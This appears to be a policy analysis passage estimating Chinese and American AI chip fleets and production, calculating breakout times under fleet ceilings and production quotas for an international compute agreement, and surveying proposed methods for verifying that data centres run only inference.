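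Most of that increase would only replace the foreign stockpile. If Huawei also made 750,000 chips with slower memory, its total for 2027 would be about 830,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than in 2026. More smuggling or better memory yields would raise that total, and further delay at CXMT would lower it.

Epoch AI's own forecast for 2028, counting only Chinese HBM, is about 1 million H100-equivalents, around 1% of Nvidia's expected output. In its optimistic case for 2030, Chinese memory makers process 2 million wafers a month and devote 30% of them to HBM. Huawei could then make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, though this estimate depends on a chip whose specifications Huawei has not published. An agreement signed in 2027 might therefore have to cover production on that scale by 2030.

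Lithography is a longer-lasting limit than memory. SMIC has no access to extreme ultraviolet machines, and its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next chips. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese replacements for the most advanced machines until after 2030. Memory currently limits how many accelerators Huawei can finish. Epoch AI expects lithography, which limits how fast each accelerator is, to matter more from about 2028, as Chinese HBM becomes more plentiful.

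### Huawei's September 2026 roadmap

At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei said it would launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). The 960DT, the training version, will arrive three quarters earlier than planned, but Huawei conceded that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). The Ascend 970 is due in late 2028, and Huawei intends each generation to have twice the computing power of the last.

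While HBM is scarce, launching a faster chip earlier adds to total computing power only if the chip does more computing with each gigabyte of memory. Demand is already well ahead of supply. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a single data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

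Huawei also said it had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that link many accelerators, to more than 370 customers. It did not say how many chips each contained, so the announcement is of little use for estimating production.

### Switching from phone chips to accelerators

SMIC's advanced lines can make both the processors in Huawei's phones and logic dies for accelerators. At the yields used above, one wafer can produce about 320 phone processors or enough dies for about 20 Ascend 950s. If SMIC used all 60,000 of its monthly advanced wafers for Ascend dies, it could supply more than 14 million accelerators a year, or about 7 million H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis also estimates that full conversion would produce tens of millions of dies a year.

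Huawei could not get HBM for that many chips. But the 950PR probably uses memory similar to LPDDR, the low-power type common in phones, which CXMT already makes in quantity. A government willing to make fewer phones could redirect the wafers used for phone processors, and some of the phone memory, to accelerators. These would move data more slowly than accelerators with HBM, but production could surge without waiting for CXMT's HBM plants.

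China could also switch some ordinary memory lines to HBM. HBM takes up only about 9% of CXMT's wafers in 2026, and SemiAnalysis's figures imply 20% in 2028. Moving more wafers to HBM is harder than switching logic lines because the dies must then be stacked and connected, and export controls cover some of the equipment for this. It would also take several months to turn the first extra wafers into finished accelerators. A quota on finished accelerators would leave all this convertible capacity in place, so a compliant state could have surge capacity several times its yearly quota.

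### The fleet inside China

Two estimates of the existing fleet, made with somewhat different methods, give almost the same total. The figures below are in H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence ranges where the estimators give them.

| Part of the fleet | Epoch AI, end of 2025 | ChinaTalk, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | About 420,000 | 460,000 (395,000 to 570,000) |
| Smuggled | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | 452,000 (193,500 to 1.3 million) |
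| Chinese brands | About 700,000, Huawei only | 904,000 (560,000 to 1.1 million) |
| Total inside China | About 1.8 million | About 1.8 million |
| Rented abroad | Not counted | 1.0 million (600,000 to 1.8 million) |

Much of the domestic part relied on foreign memory. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei used the stockpile of foreign HBM to build Ascends equivalent to about 570,000 H100s, more than 60% of ChinaTalk's figure for Chinese brands. China could not simply repeat that production after a breakout.

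The totals agree partly because ChinaTalk took its figures for Huawei and most legal imports from Epoch AI. A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing Chinese models need and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented chips. Its author describes this method as less precise, with more guesswork. ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

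The rented chips matter less for a breakout because they are in other countries, many of them in Southeast Asia, and the host governments could cut off access. They would matter more if an agreement limited the chips a state could use rather than the chips it held on its territory.

Koopmanschap and Barten give a different figure for China, 1.12 million "chips" out of 20.2 million worldwide, which they attribute to Epoch AI. The figure is almost certainly in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5%, and 1.12 million is 5.5% of 20.2 million. The number of physical chips must be much larger. ChinaTalk counts about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s alone, each with only 0.15 times the computing power of an H100, and adding the other legal imports and Huawei's chips brings the total to about 3.2 million. The 1.12 million excludes smuggled chips.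 Including Epoch AI's median estimate for those raises China's share to nearly 9%.

According to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), China officially reported 788 exaFLOP per second of AI computing power at 16-bit precision in June 2025. An exaFLOP is 10^18 operations, so this equals about 800,000 H100s. IDC expected 1,037 exaFLOP per second by the end of the year, or about 1.05 million H100s. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to an official speech that gave a year-end figure of 1,590, which would equal 1.6 million H100s if it used the same precision. These totals are in the same range as the independent estimates, but it is unclear which chips officials counted.

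The fleet has grown since then, mostly through domestic production. Nvidia made no official shipments to China in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had American licences to sell H200 chips there, but that conflicting American and Chinese rules held the chips up at customs. Adding 1.1 million H100-equivalents of Chinese output to the 1.8 million gives about 2.9 million at the end of 2026. This total excludes any newly smuggled chips and doesn't subtract broken ones.

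### The American fleet on the same measure

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 14.3 million H100-equivalents. Adding the cloud company CoreWeave and Elon Musk's xAI brings the total to about 15.7 million. This total only approximates the American fleet, because it includes some chips in data centres outside the United States and excludes smaller American owners.

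In its letter, the House committee proposed using export controls to keep China's total computing power, including chips it makes itself, at or below 10% of America's. The US would be imposing this fleet ceiling unilaterally. On these figures, China was already at about 11% if smuggled chips are included.

The gap in yearly additions is wider. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so about 13.5 million H100-equivalents were new. American companies probably took about 10 million of them. For 2026, Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million. If the United States keeps its recent share of world sales, about 17 million of those would go there. Google's TPUs add several million more, including 2 million in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The United States is therefore adding more than 20 million H100-equivalents in 2026,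 compared with about 1.1 million from Chinese makers.

Measuring in H100-equivalents probably overstates China's computing power, because Huawei's software is less mature and its chips achieve less of their rated speed in practice. However, it understates the value of chips such as the H20, which have little computing power but fast memory and are useful for inference.

### What open sources cannot reveal

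Smuggling accounts for most of the uncertainty about the fleet inside China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates of the number of smuggled chips. The first uses indictments and press investigations to add up chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains, then scales the total up for undetected cases, which gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by their likely sales, which gives a median of 700,000. Nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities detect, and Epoch AI allows for a range of 10% to 80%.

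A single new case can change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news that employees of the server maker Supermicro had allegedly diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Customs data provide further evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The mismatch is consistent with smuggling, but it doesn't show which chips were in the servers or who has them now.

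Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips but not where the chips are, and it treats all Chinese customers as one group. Outsiders cannot tell from such data how many accelerators the Chinese government or military controls, or how many are in storage. SemiAnalysis also reports that Huawei is building its own fabs, which SemiAnalysis's forecast of SMIC's capacity does not cover.

Uncertainty about the existing fleet may be a bigger problem for a treaty than uncertainty about production. The high and low estimates of smuggled chips differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than Chinese companies are likely to make in 2026. Inspectors could enforce a production quota perfectly and still not know whether those chips existed.

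## Calculating breakout time under each kind of limit

If China left an agreement at the end of 2026 and used every accelerator it owns for one training run, it could perform 10^27 FLOP in about ten days. A limit on chip production would change that time by about an hour, because hardly any new chips would arrive in ten days. Production matters when the stock of chips allowed under the agreement is small, or when a dangerous training run would take much more than 10^27 FLOP.

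### The formula

Suppose a state has F accelerators on the day it breaks out, its plants add s more per year, and each chip performs k useful FLOP per year. By time t, the old fleet has performed F·k·t FLOP. The plants have made s·t new chips by then, but these have been running for only half the period on average, so they have performed s·k·t²/2. The total is:

C(t) = F·k·t + s·k·t²/2

The two terms are equal at t = 2F/s. A state that owns a million chips and makes a million a year would wait two years for the new chips to match the work of the old ones. With 100,000 chips and the same plants, it would wait 73 days.

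Extra output also takes time to arrive, since a wafer needs months to become a working chip in a data centre. With a lag of ℓ, the new-chip term becomes s·k·(t − ℓ)²/2 and stays at zero until ℓ has passed. The lag applies only to extra output. If the plants were already making a lawful quota of q chips a year, those chips keep coming at the old rate:

C(t) = k·[F·t + q·t²/2 + (s − q)·(t − ℓ)²/2]

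A single value for ℓ is a simplification. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the total delay grows with the amount of compute, so a very large surge would probably arrive later than a small one.

### A worked example

An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so we assume they achieve 40% of the peak. Each then performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day, or 1.26 × 10^22 a year. Training at 8-bit precision would roughly halve all the times below.

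This calculation assumes a dangerous run of 10^27 FLOP, the limit that Miotti and Aguirre both chose. That is about 15 times the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 in Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* Dividing 10^27 by k gives about 79,000 chip-years.

| Fleet at breakout | No new chips | A million a year, at once | A million a year, after four months |
|---|---|---|---|
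| 1,000,000 | 29 days | 28 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 289 days | 113 days | 202 days |

The plants save at most one day for the larger fleet and between three and six months for the smaller one. With a four-month lag, any fleet above about 238,000 chips finishes the run before the first extra chip arrives, so a limit on surge capacity could not slow that run.

A state with no accelerators and the same fabs would need about 267 days. Reducing its fleet from a million chips to 100,000 adds 173 days to its breakout time, but removing the last 100,000 adds only another 65, because by then most of the remaining danger comes from the fabs.

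Preparation time has a similar effect. Engineers might need three months to move chips, connect them and adapt their software. That would lengthen the million-chip breakout from 29 days to 119, but the 100,000-chip breakout only from 202 days to 227, because the plants could make more chips during those months. A state could also do some of the preparation before it openly broke any rule.

### The Chinese and American fleets

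China is estimated to have about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and to produce 1.1 million a year. The large American companies would own about 36 million and add some 20 million a year. For a Chinese surge, the table uses 7 million H100-equivalents a year, which SMIC might supply if it used all its advanced wafers for Ascend chips with slower memory. The table assumes the extra chips start to arrive after six months.

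| Size of run | China, existing chips only | China, with 2026 output | China, with a surge | United States, with 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days | 19 hours |
| 10^28 FLOP | 100 days | 95 days | 95 days | 8 days |
| 10^29 FLOP | 2.7 years | 2.0 years | 1.4 years | 76 days |

Chinese fabs make little difference to breakout time until the training run approaches 10^29 FLOP, a hundred times the limit in the loosest proposals. An agreement signed now with only a production quota would therefore leave breakout times for smaller runs unchanged in both China and the United States.

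The choice of 10^27 is arbitrary. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, which is why they set their own limit a thousand times lower. If the true figure is ten times higher than a negotiator assumes, a state that relies on its existing fleet needs ten times as long to reach it. A state that relies on new chips needs only about three times as long, because the total computation those chips have done grows with the square of time. This uncertainty therefore affects estimates of breakout time less when the existing fleet is small.

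The surge figure is also uncertain, and data-centre power may limit it more than factories do. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that supplies 170 megawatts to an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend chips. At that ratio, each year's 7 million additional H100-equivalents would need nearly 15 gigawatts of new data-centre power. China might manage that, but probably not within six months of deciding to.

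### Can the whole fleet work on one run?

The ten-day figure assumes that every chip in China can work on the same training run. In practice, the chips are at many sites, belong to many companies and come in several incompatible types. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than how much compute a country can bring together for one developer.

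The Horinger site is a useful test case because it is large by Chinese standards. Alone, it would need almost a year to perform 10^27 FLOP. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest American site, could do the same work in about 25 days, as Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7% of its capacity. With the 141,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projects for early 2028, Horinger would need about 205 days.

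Huawei is trying to build larger systems. Peddie reports that in September 2026 it presented an architecture for a million processors. But its next supernode will link only 4,096 Ascend 960 chips instead of the planned 15,488, according to the Taiwanese report SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (2026). Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the food-delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. If the claim is true, Chinese engineers can already run clusters of that size.

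A state could also link separate sites. Rahman modelled a much harder case, in which an evader trains across thousands of small groups of 16 H100s joined by ordinary 100-megabit internet connections. Each group trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before all the groups average their results. For a run on the scale of GPT-5, with 2,880 groups, the chips do about 42% of the useful work they would do in a single cluster. The small groups also lack the memory for a model of the ideal size. After allowing for this, the result is only as good as a well-designed central run with less than a third as much compute again.

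A government that had openly broken out would have no reason to accept those conditions and could use whole data centres and dedicated fibre. Rahman cites a 2025 analysis by Sevilla and Troynikov, who found it technically feasible to train across 23 large data centres joined by 4,800 kilometres of cable. If China linked ten sites the size of Horinger and lost 30% of their output by doing so, it would need about 51 days to perform 10^27 FLOP. That seems more realistic than ten days for a country that had prepared, and it still leaves little time for new chips to matter.

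A limit on the size of each site would therefore lengthen a breakout mainly by adding preparation time. It could usefully supplement a fleet ceiling but is a poor substitute for one, because a state can lay cable between sites faster than it can build a chip industry.

### How a quota changes the fleet

A production quota shrinks the fleet slowly, if at all. If a state makes q chips a year and each lasts L years, the fleet eventually settles at q·L, because as many chips then retire each year as are made. A quota of 200,000 H100-equivalents a year and a chip life of five years would lead to a fleet of a million.

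The chips that existed at signing have to retire first. If the ages of China's 2.9 million H100-equivalents were spread evenly from zero to five years, that quota would shrink the fleet to about 1.8 million after three years and a million after five. But the fleet skews younger than that because output has been growing. In the extreme case, where every chip was new at signing, the fleet would grow to 3.9 million over five years before the old chips failed. That would increase the breakout reserve by a third in the agreement's first years, when trust would presumably be lowest.

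Owners also have some control over how long chips stay in use. A state that could not buy replacements would run old accelerators for longer, and if each ran for eight years, the same quota would support a fleet of 1.6 million. An agreement could require owners to destroy chips at a fixed age, but inspectors would then have to count the fleet, which is most of the work of enforcing a fleet ceiling. A ceiling would also take effect as soon as the surplus chips were gone.

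If chips last five years, China would have to limit production to 20,000 H100-equivalents a year to bring its fleet down to the 100,000 chips in the worked example. That is less than 2% of its estimated output in 2026. A quota loose enough for Beijing to accept would probably leave a fleet so large that existing chips would determine the breakout time.

### Surge capacity under a quota

The table shows how much spare plant capacity would help a state under a quota with a run of 10^29 FLOP. The run starts once a quota of 200,000 chips a year has reduced the Chinese fleet to a million, and extra chips are again assumed to arrive after six months. The first row supposes that China had kept making 1.1 million chips a year instead, which would give it a fleet of 5.5 million with the same chip life.

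| Rule before breakout | Fleet | Output after breakout | Time to 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quota | 5.5 million | 7 million a year | 13 months |
| Quota only | 1 million | 7 million a year | 22 months |
| Quota and equipment limit | 1 million | 200,000 a year | 5.2 years |

The quota alone adds about nine months to breakout time, after years of lost production. Also limiting equipment, so that the plants cannot exceed the quota even after a breakout, adds more than three further years. The same is true of a fleet ceiling of a million chips, because a state would need to make about 200,000 chips a year to replace worn-out ones and could keep much larger plants for that purpose.

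This kind of equipment limit would be very hard to negotiate. Most of the assumed surge comes from lines that make phone processors, so the limit would have to cover those lines as well as those that make accelerators. Memory plants might be easier to limit, but this would help only if the surge needed high-bandwidth memory. Chips with slower memory would fall outside that limit, though they would also be worse at training.

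Surge capacity changes over time even without a treaty. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. So China could be making many more accelerators by 2028 and still fall further behind in computing power. Under a quota counted in chips, China would appear to be catching up with the United States.

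### A low ceiling depends on an accurate count

A low fleet ceiling gives the longest breakout times, but a small number of hidden chips can cancel that advantage. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that governments might be unable to locate many older chips, and that these untracked chips set a lower bound on the size of training run that inspectors can reliably detect.

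If China declared 100,000 H100-equivalents and hid all its smuggled chips, a 10^27 run would take 38 days instead of 289, based on Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. The low estimate gives 74 days and the high one 17. China would be unlikely to hide all of them, since many are in commercial use. But under a low ceiling, missing a few hundred thousand would change the breakout time more than anything the fabs could produce in the first few months. With the present fleet of 2.9 million, the same error changes it by a day or two.

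### Better software shortens every estimate

All these times assume that the software stays the same. If its efficiency triples every year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, work that now takes 100,000 chips 289 days would take them 96 days after one year and 11 days after three. To keep the breakout time constant, the parties would have to cut the ceiling to about 3,700 chips over those three years.

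Progress might be slower under an agreement that restricted research, and Rahman assumes 50% a year in that case. The 289 days would then fall to 86 after three years, and a ceiling would have to drop to about 30,000 chips to compensate. These rates differ enough that a negotiator should probably care more about the research restrictions than about whether the ceiling is 100,000 or 200,000.

Software progress also limits how long a training run can usefully last. If software improves threefold a year, a developer planning to train for more than about 11 months would do better to start later with improved methods. If it improves 50% a year, the limit is about two and a half years. Rahman assumes that no run lasts more than two years. On that assumption, a fleet of fewer than about 40,000 chips could not reach 10^27 FLOP without new chips. The 2.7-year run in the earlier table would also be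 too long to be worth starting.

An agreement may also restrict the use of better methods without stopping their discovery. Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, points out that a defector could then apply all the banned techniques almost at once, gaining years of software progress at the start of a breakout.

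### Comparison with published estimates

Plan A would pause software progress from about 2030 while total compute continued to grow. Forethought calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033, and 100 times more than that by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

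Gan obtains much longer times. In that model, compute grows 16-fold in the first two years of the pause, so the time for a single training run of fixed size would fall to a sixteenth. The follower's catch-up time falls more slowly, from 12 months to 8.6 months after one year and 6 months after two.

More compute speeds up research less than it speeds up a training run. A fleet ten times as large finishes a fixed run ten times as fast, but it makes research only five times as fast in the AI Futures Project's estimate and about three times as fast in Gan's model. The follower gets 81% of its initial progress by absorbing the leader's ideas, which in Gan's model does not depend on how many chips the follower has.

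A state needs experiments, failed runs and further training before it has a dangerous system, so the formula in this section gives a lower bound on breakout time. It also exaggerates the benefit of a smaller fleet, because a fleet ceiling slows only the parts of this work that use a lot of compute. Gan's figures may be closer to what a government would experience, but they assume a rate of copying that nobody has measured.

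Proposals for a pause differ on whether compute should grow during it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, argues that it should, because governments can guard chips more easily than algorithms and developers with plenty of compute can use safer but less efficient methods. Forethought leans towards first banning new compute and fab construction while allowing slow progress in software. Its best argument is that the parties could lift such a ban later if verification worked well, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres and fabs if verification failed. The worked examples support this argument, because once a large fleet exists, limits on production are almost useless against a fast breakout.

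### What the other side can do in the meantime

Gan writes that a response is timely only if the time to detect a violation plus the time to restart is less than the violator's catch-up time. A fixed deadline for detection fails as compute grows. If the parties designed their inspections to detect cheating within a year, and a follower cheated one year into the pause, inspectors who found out ten months later would have met the deadline but been too late.

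If one state responds to the other's breakout by racing, the relative size of their fleets matters more than the absolute size. The United States could finish a 10^27 training run first even if it learned of a Chinese breakout nine days after it began, or nearly three months after for a 10^28 run. China has no comparable protection, because the American fleet would finish the smaller run in 19 hours and the larger one in eight days. Chinese planners might reasonably see the American reserve as the greater danger.

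The production gap, about 18-fold on the figures above, is further evidence that the American lead would grow if there were no limits. The Hudson Institute cites a larger gap from the Institute for Progress, which puts Huawei's output at only 1% to 2% of America's.

Equal fleet ceilings would remove this imbalance, but whichever state started first would finish first, since with a million chips each, both would need 29 days for 10^27 FLOP. Gan similarly finds that a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and that deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

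At 100,000 chips each, there would be more time to react, but fab output would determine which side broke out first. If both sides returned to their 2026 output after four months, China would need about 199 days to break out and the United States about 145. The American figure depends on Taiwan and South Korea continuing to supply chips and memory, so Beijing would have a further reason to insist on limits there.

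Plan A deals with the imbalance by placing new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could easily destroy them. Each side would also keep a smaller "cold storage" stock in proportion to its fleet before the deal. According to Forethought, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%, but their shares of cold storage would be 80% and 8%. If the deal collapsed and both sides destroyed the data centres, the American advantage would grow from about 2:1 to 10:1, so China would have a strong reason not to go through with the destruction. The parties would also have to destroy the fabs, or a defector could soon rebuild. Even starting with no chips, China would need only about 139 days at its 2026 chip output to reach 10^27 FLOP.

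Racing to build superintelligence helps only if the main danger is that the other side builds it first. Scher and colleagues fear that it would be catastrophic whoever built it, including the United States. In their view, the parties would have to stop the training run itself, by sabotage or attack if necessary, and a larger American fleet of chips would not give them more time to do so.

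## Can a fleet be held to inference?

A training-use cap works only if other states can tell what the chips are doing. Chips look the same whether they are serving a chatbot or training its successor, but the two kinds of work differ in several ways that inspectors could use. By late 2026, engineers had tested many parts of a monitoring system, often on small models, but nobody had assembled a complete one.

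### What inspectors could measure

Training and inference differ most clearly in the traffic between servers. In conventional training, each group of chips processes part of the data, works out how to adjust the model's parameters (the internal numbers that training changes), and exchanges these adjustments, called gradients, with the other groups. A full set of gradients takes up about as much space as the model itself. During inference, a group of chips mostly receives and sends tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write.

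Memory use differs too. For inference, a chip holds the model's parameters and some data about current conversations. Training also needs room for gradients and running averages of past gradients, so it typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with one or two for inference. Power use is a weaker clue. Chips in a training run tend to work and wait in step, while the load from inference rises and falls with the number of users.

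In an earlier MIRI study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings would be reliable against a government trying to deceive inspectors. Inspectors could improve the readings by getting temporary access to the code, recording how known jobs behave, and using those records to classify jobs elsewhere.

Rerunning declared work gives much stronger evidence. The data centre keeps a record of every job, and inspectors rerun a random sample to check that the results match. They then add up the computing time that the declared jobs needed. If that accounts for nearly all of the chips' time, too little was left for a banned training run. But the jobs contain secret models and customers' data, so both governments would have to trust the computers that rerun them.

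### Limiting the traffic between machines

Inspectors could also restrict the connections between groups of chips, so that text can pass through but gradients mostly cannot. They would need to see only the cables and network equipment, not any code or data.

Scher and Thiergart worked through an example using Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and groups of 128 H100s, with fast links inside each group. During training, each group had to send about 810 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second. For inference, the same group would take in about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less than in training.

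Newer training methods need less communication, so Scher and Thiergart allow for a 10,000-fold reduction, to about 13 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which is enough for text but would still make training roughly 100 times slower. Loading the Llama model at that speed would take 75 days, so operators would need a switch that occasionally allowed full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. Images and video would also need exemptions or extra supervision.

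Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build this in under two years, mostly from existing technology. They present the numbers as an illustration, and the limit would need regular revision. If the chips in a group became ten times as fast, inference would need 850 kilobytes per second, well above the limit, unless operators compressed the tokens. They probably could, since Scher and Thiergart expect a token to take up less than one bit. Meanwhile, better training methods would lower the safe limit.

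### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. Developers use this method to improve reasoning and to train models to act as agents. Generating the attempts is inference and can take up most of the computation. An inspector cannot tell from a server's traffic alone whether the text it produces is for a customer or for later training.

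This makes bandwidth limits less effective. Suppose that updating the model takes a tenth of the work in a run, and generating attempts takes the rest. A limit that made the updates 100 times slower would make the whole run only about 11 times longer. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that inference to produce training data might one day make up most of the cost of training.

A treaty could count the generated attempts towards a run's total FLOP. But inspectors would then have to know the purpose of each inference job, which is harder to establish than the amount of traffic.

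The 2026 essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that existing prototypes for verifying inference would probably not slow training much. Its author thinks that any one of three stricter standards would be enough with current training methods:

- Inspectors can account for more than 95% of the chips' computation.
- They erase the servers' memory every few minutes.
- They rerun outputs so precisely that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry hidden information.

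The author expects that developers would need at least a year to find new methods that worked under such conditions, but does not promise this if AI systems are already doing research quickly. When first publishing the essay, the author knew of no prototype that met any of the standards. In a later note, the author describes the standards as feasible at short notice and expects prototypes of some within months, with the first and third most likely to work.

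Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference, but checking outputs could restore much of it. If operators may run only models on an approved list, inspectors can check whether an approved model produced a given output by rerunning the model on the same input. A model in training keeps changing, so its outputs would not match those of any model on the list.

### Monitoring from outside the chip

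*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya published by MIRI, gives the most detailed plan for holding a fleet to inference. The plan assumes that the two governments are rivals and that neither trusts any chip the other has made.

Devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving each group of servers. They convert it into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the underlying data but do not reveal it. Only the hashes go to the other government. The operator keeps the original data, and inspectors can later demand a random sample of it.

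The sample goes to a sealed room inside the same data centre. There, at least three small computer clusters rerun the work, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspecting government and one by a third party. They release a verdict only if they all agree. Splitters made of plain glass fibre let both governments see exactly what leaves the room.

Cankaya avoids relying on mutually trusted chips because nobody knows how to prove that a chip has no hidden flaw. Researchers have built sabotaged chips whose layout looks normal and whose changes are almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. This matters especially for China because American inspectors would have little reason to trust a monitor made by SMIC, and China little reason to trust an American one.

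Inspectors need relatively few random checks to have a good chance of finding a violation, however large the fleet is. If 1% of jobs break the rules, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99^300). If 0.1% do, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. How much a missed violation matters depends on the treaty's limit. One per cent of China's estimated fleet would need almost three years to perform 10^27 FLOP, but only about a day to perform 10^24. Inspectors would need to check much more thoroughly under the MIRI draft's low limit than under a limit of 10^27.

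Cankaya describes the system as a draft and lists many open problems. The main parts are at very different stages.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial products; Frankfurt's stock exchange uses 60 devices | A tested version that rival governments can cross-check |
| Removing hidden signals from traffic | A prototype from Rice University on a programmable switch | A version in fixed hardware, which is harder to tamper with |
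| Exact reruns | A demonstration on a model with 4 billion parameters | Software fast enough for routine use |
| Memory checks | Early experiments in wiping memory | A demonstration that a network probe can tell one server's memory from another's |
| AI inspectors | A demonstration that classified training and inference from power, memory and temperature data | Evidence that they resist deliberate deception |
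| Cryptographic proofs of inference | A proof for a 13-billion-parameter model | Proofs that reproduce a chip's exact rounding errors |

The exact reruns are the most encouraging result. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, so inspectors who rerun a calculation normally have to tolerate small mismatches. The essay on slowing training estimates that current prototypes leave about 1% of output unexplained, a hundred times more than the essay's standard allows. Cankaya's method records how the original chips grouped their calculations and reproduces the same rounding, so it could in principle remove the need for that tolerance. But the reruns used a model with 4 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model.

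Erasing memory every few minutes looks much less practical. Cankaya estimates that overwriting the working memory in a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and overwriting their solid-state drives would take hours.

Cryptographic proofs would remove the need for a sealed room, because an operator could prove that it had run a declared model without revealing the data. The proof for the 13-billion-parameter model covered 2,048 tokens and took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100, an older accelerator. At that speed, 300 checks would take nearly three days on one chip, or about 40 minutes on 100 chips. Frontier models are much larger, but the computing time is no longer absurd for random checks.

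Cankaya wants a system that governments could install within weeks or months for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Those targets seem optimistic for equipment that must withstand the intelligence services of two major powers. The system would also require guards, sensors for radio signals and a record of everyone who touches the machines. More generally, Scher and Thiergart expect physical access to make up for missing technology, so the parties could start sooner if Beijing and Washington tolerated more intrusive inspections.

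### Monitors on the chip and the power switch

A monitor attached to each accelerator could observe its work more directly. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would take snapshots of the accelerator's memory and control which other chips it could communicate with. If someone tampered with the processor, its enclosure would destroy the chip. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. The essay also suggests that robust on-chip features might take governments about two years of work.

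Such a processor could also block the accelerator from running unless each batch of work is approved. This would go further than monitoring, because a failed check would stop the chip. A cruder method is to cut the power to the building. Either method would keep a suspicious run from continuing while governments disputed it.

Automatic shutdown requires very few false alarms. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of jobs a day, so even a one-in-a-million error rate would produce several false alarms daily. A faulty memory chip or a software bug could shut down lawful services. The parties would probably want to investigate before turning anything off, and Cankaya leaves the rules for these investigations to future work. A slow investigation would lose some of the time the switch was supposed to save.

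### Could a state build chips only for inference?

Treaty negotiators might hope to avoid this monitoring by exempting chips that cannot train. Huawei seems to make such a chip, since it sells separate versions of its Ascend accelerators for different jobs. The PR version is named for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's request, and recommendation, which means choosing products or videos for users. The DT version is named for decode, the stage in which a model writes its answer one token at a time, and training.

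The 950PR and 950DT share a logic die. They also have the same computing speed and equally fast links to other chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. Huawei gave the 950PR cheaper memory to reduce its customers' costs, according to a company speech (Xu 2025, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*). The table compares both chips with the H100.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 |
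|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 10^15 | 10^15 | 2 × 10^15 |
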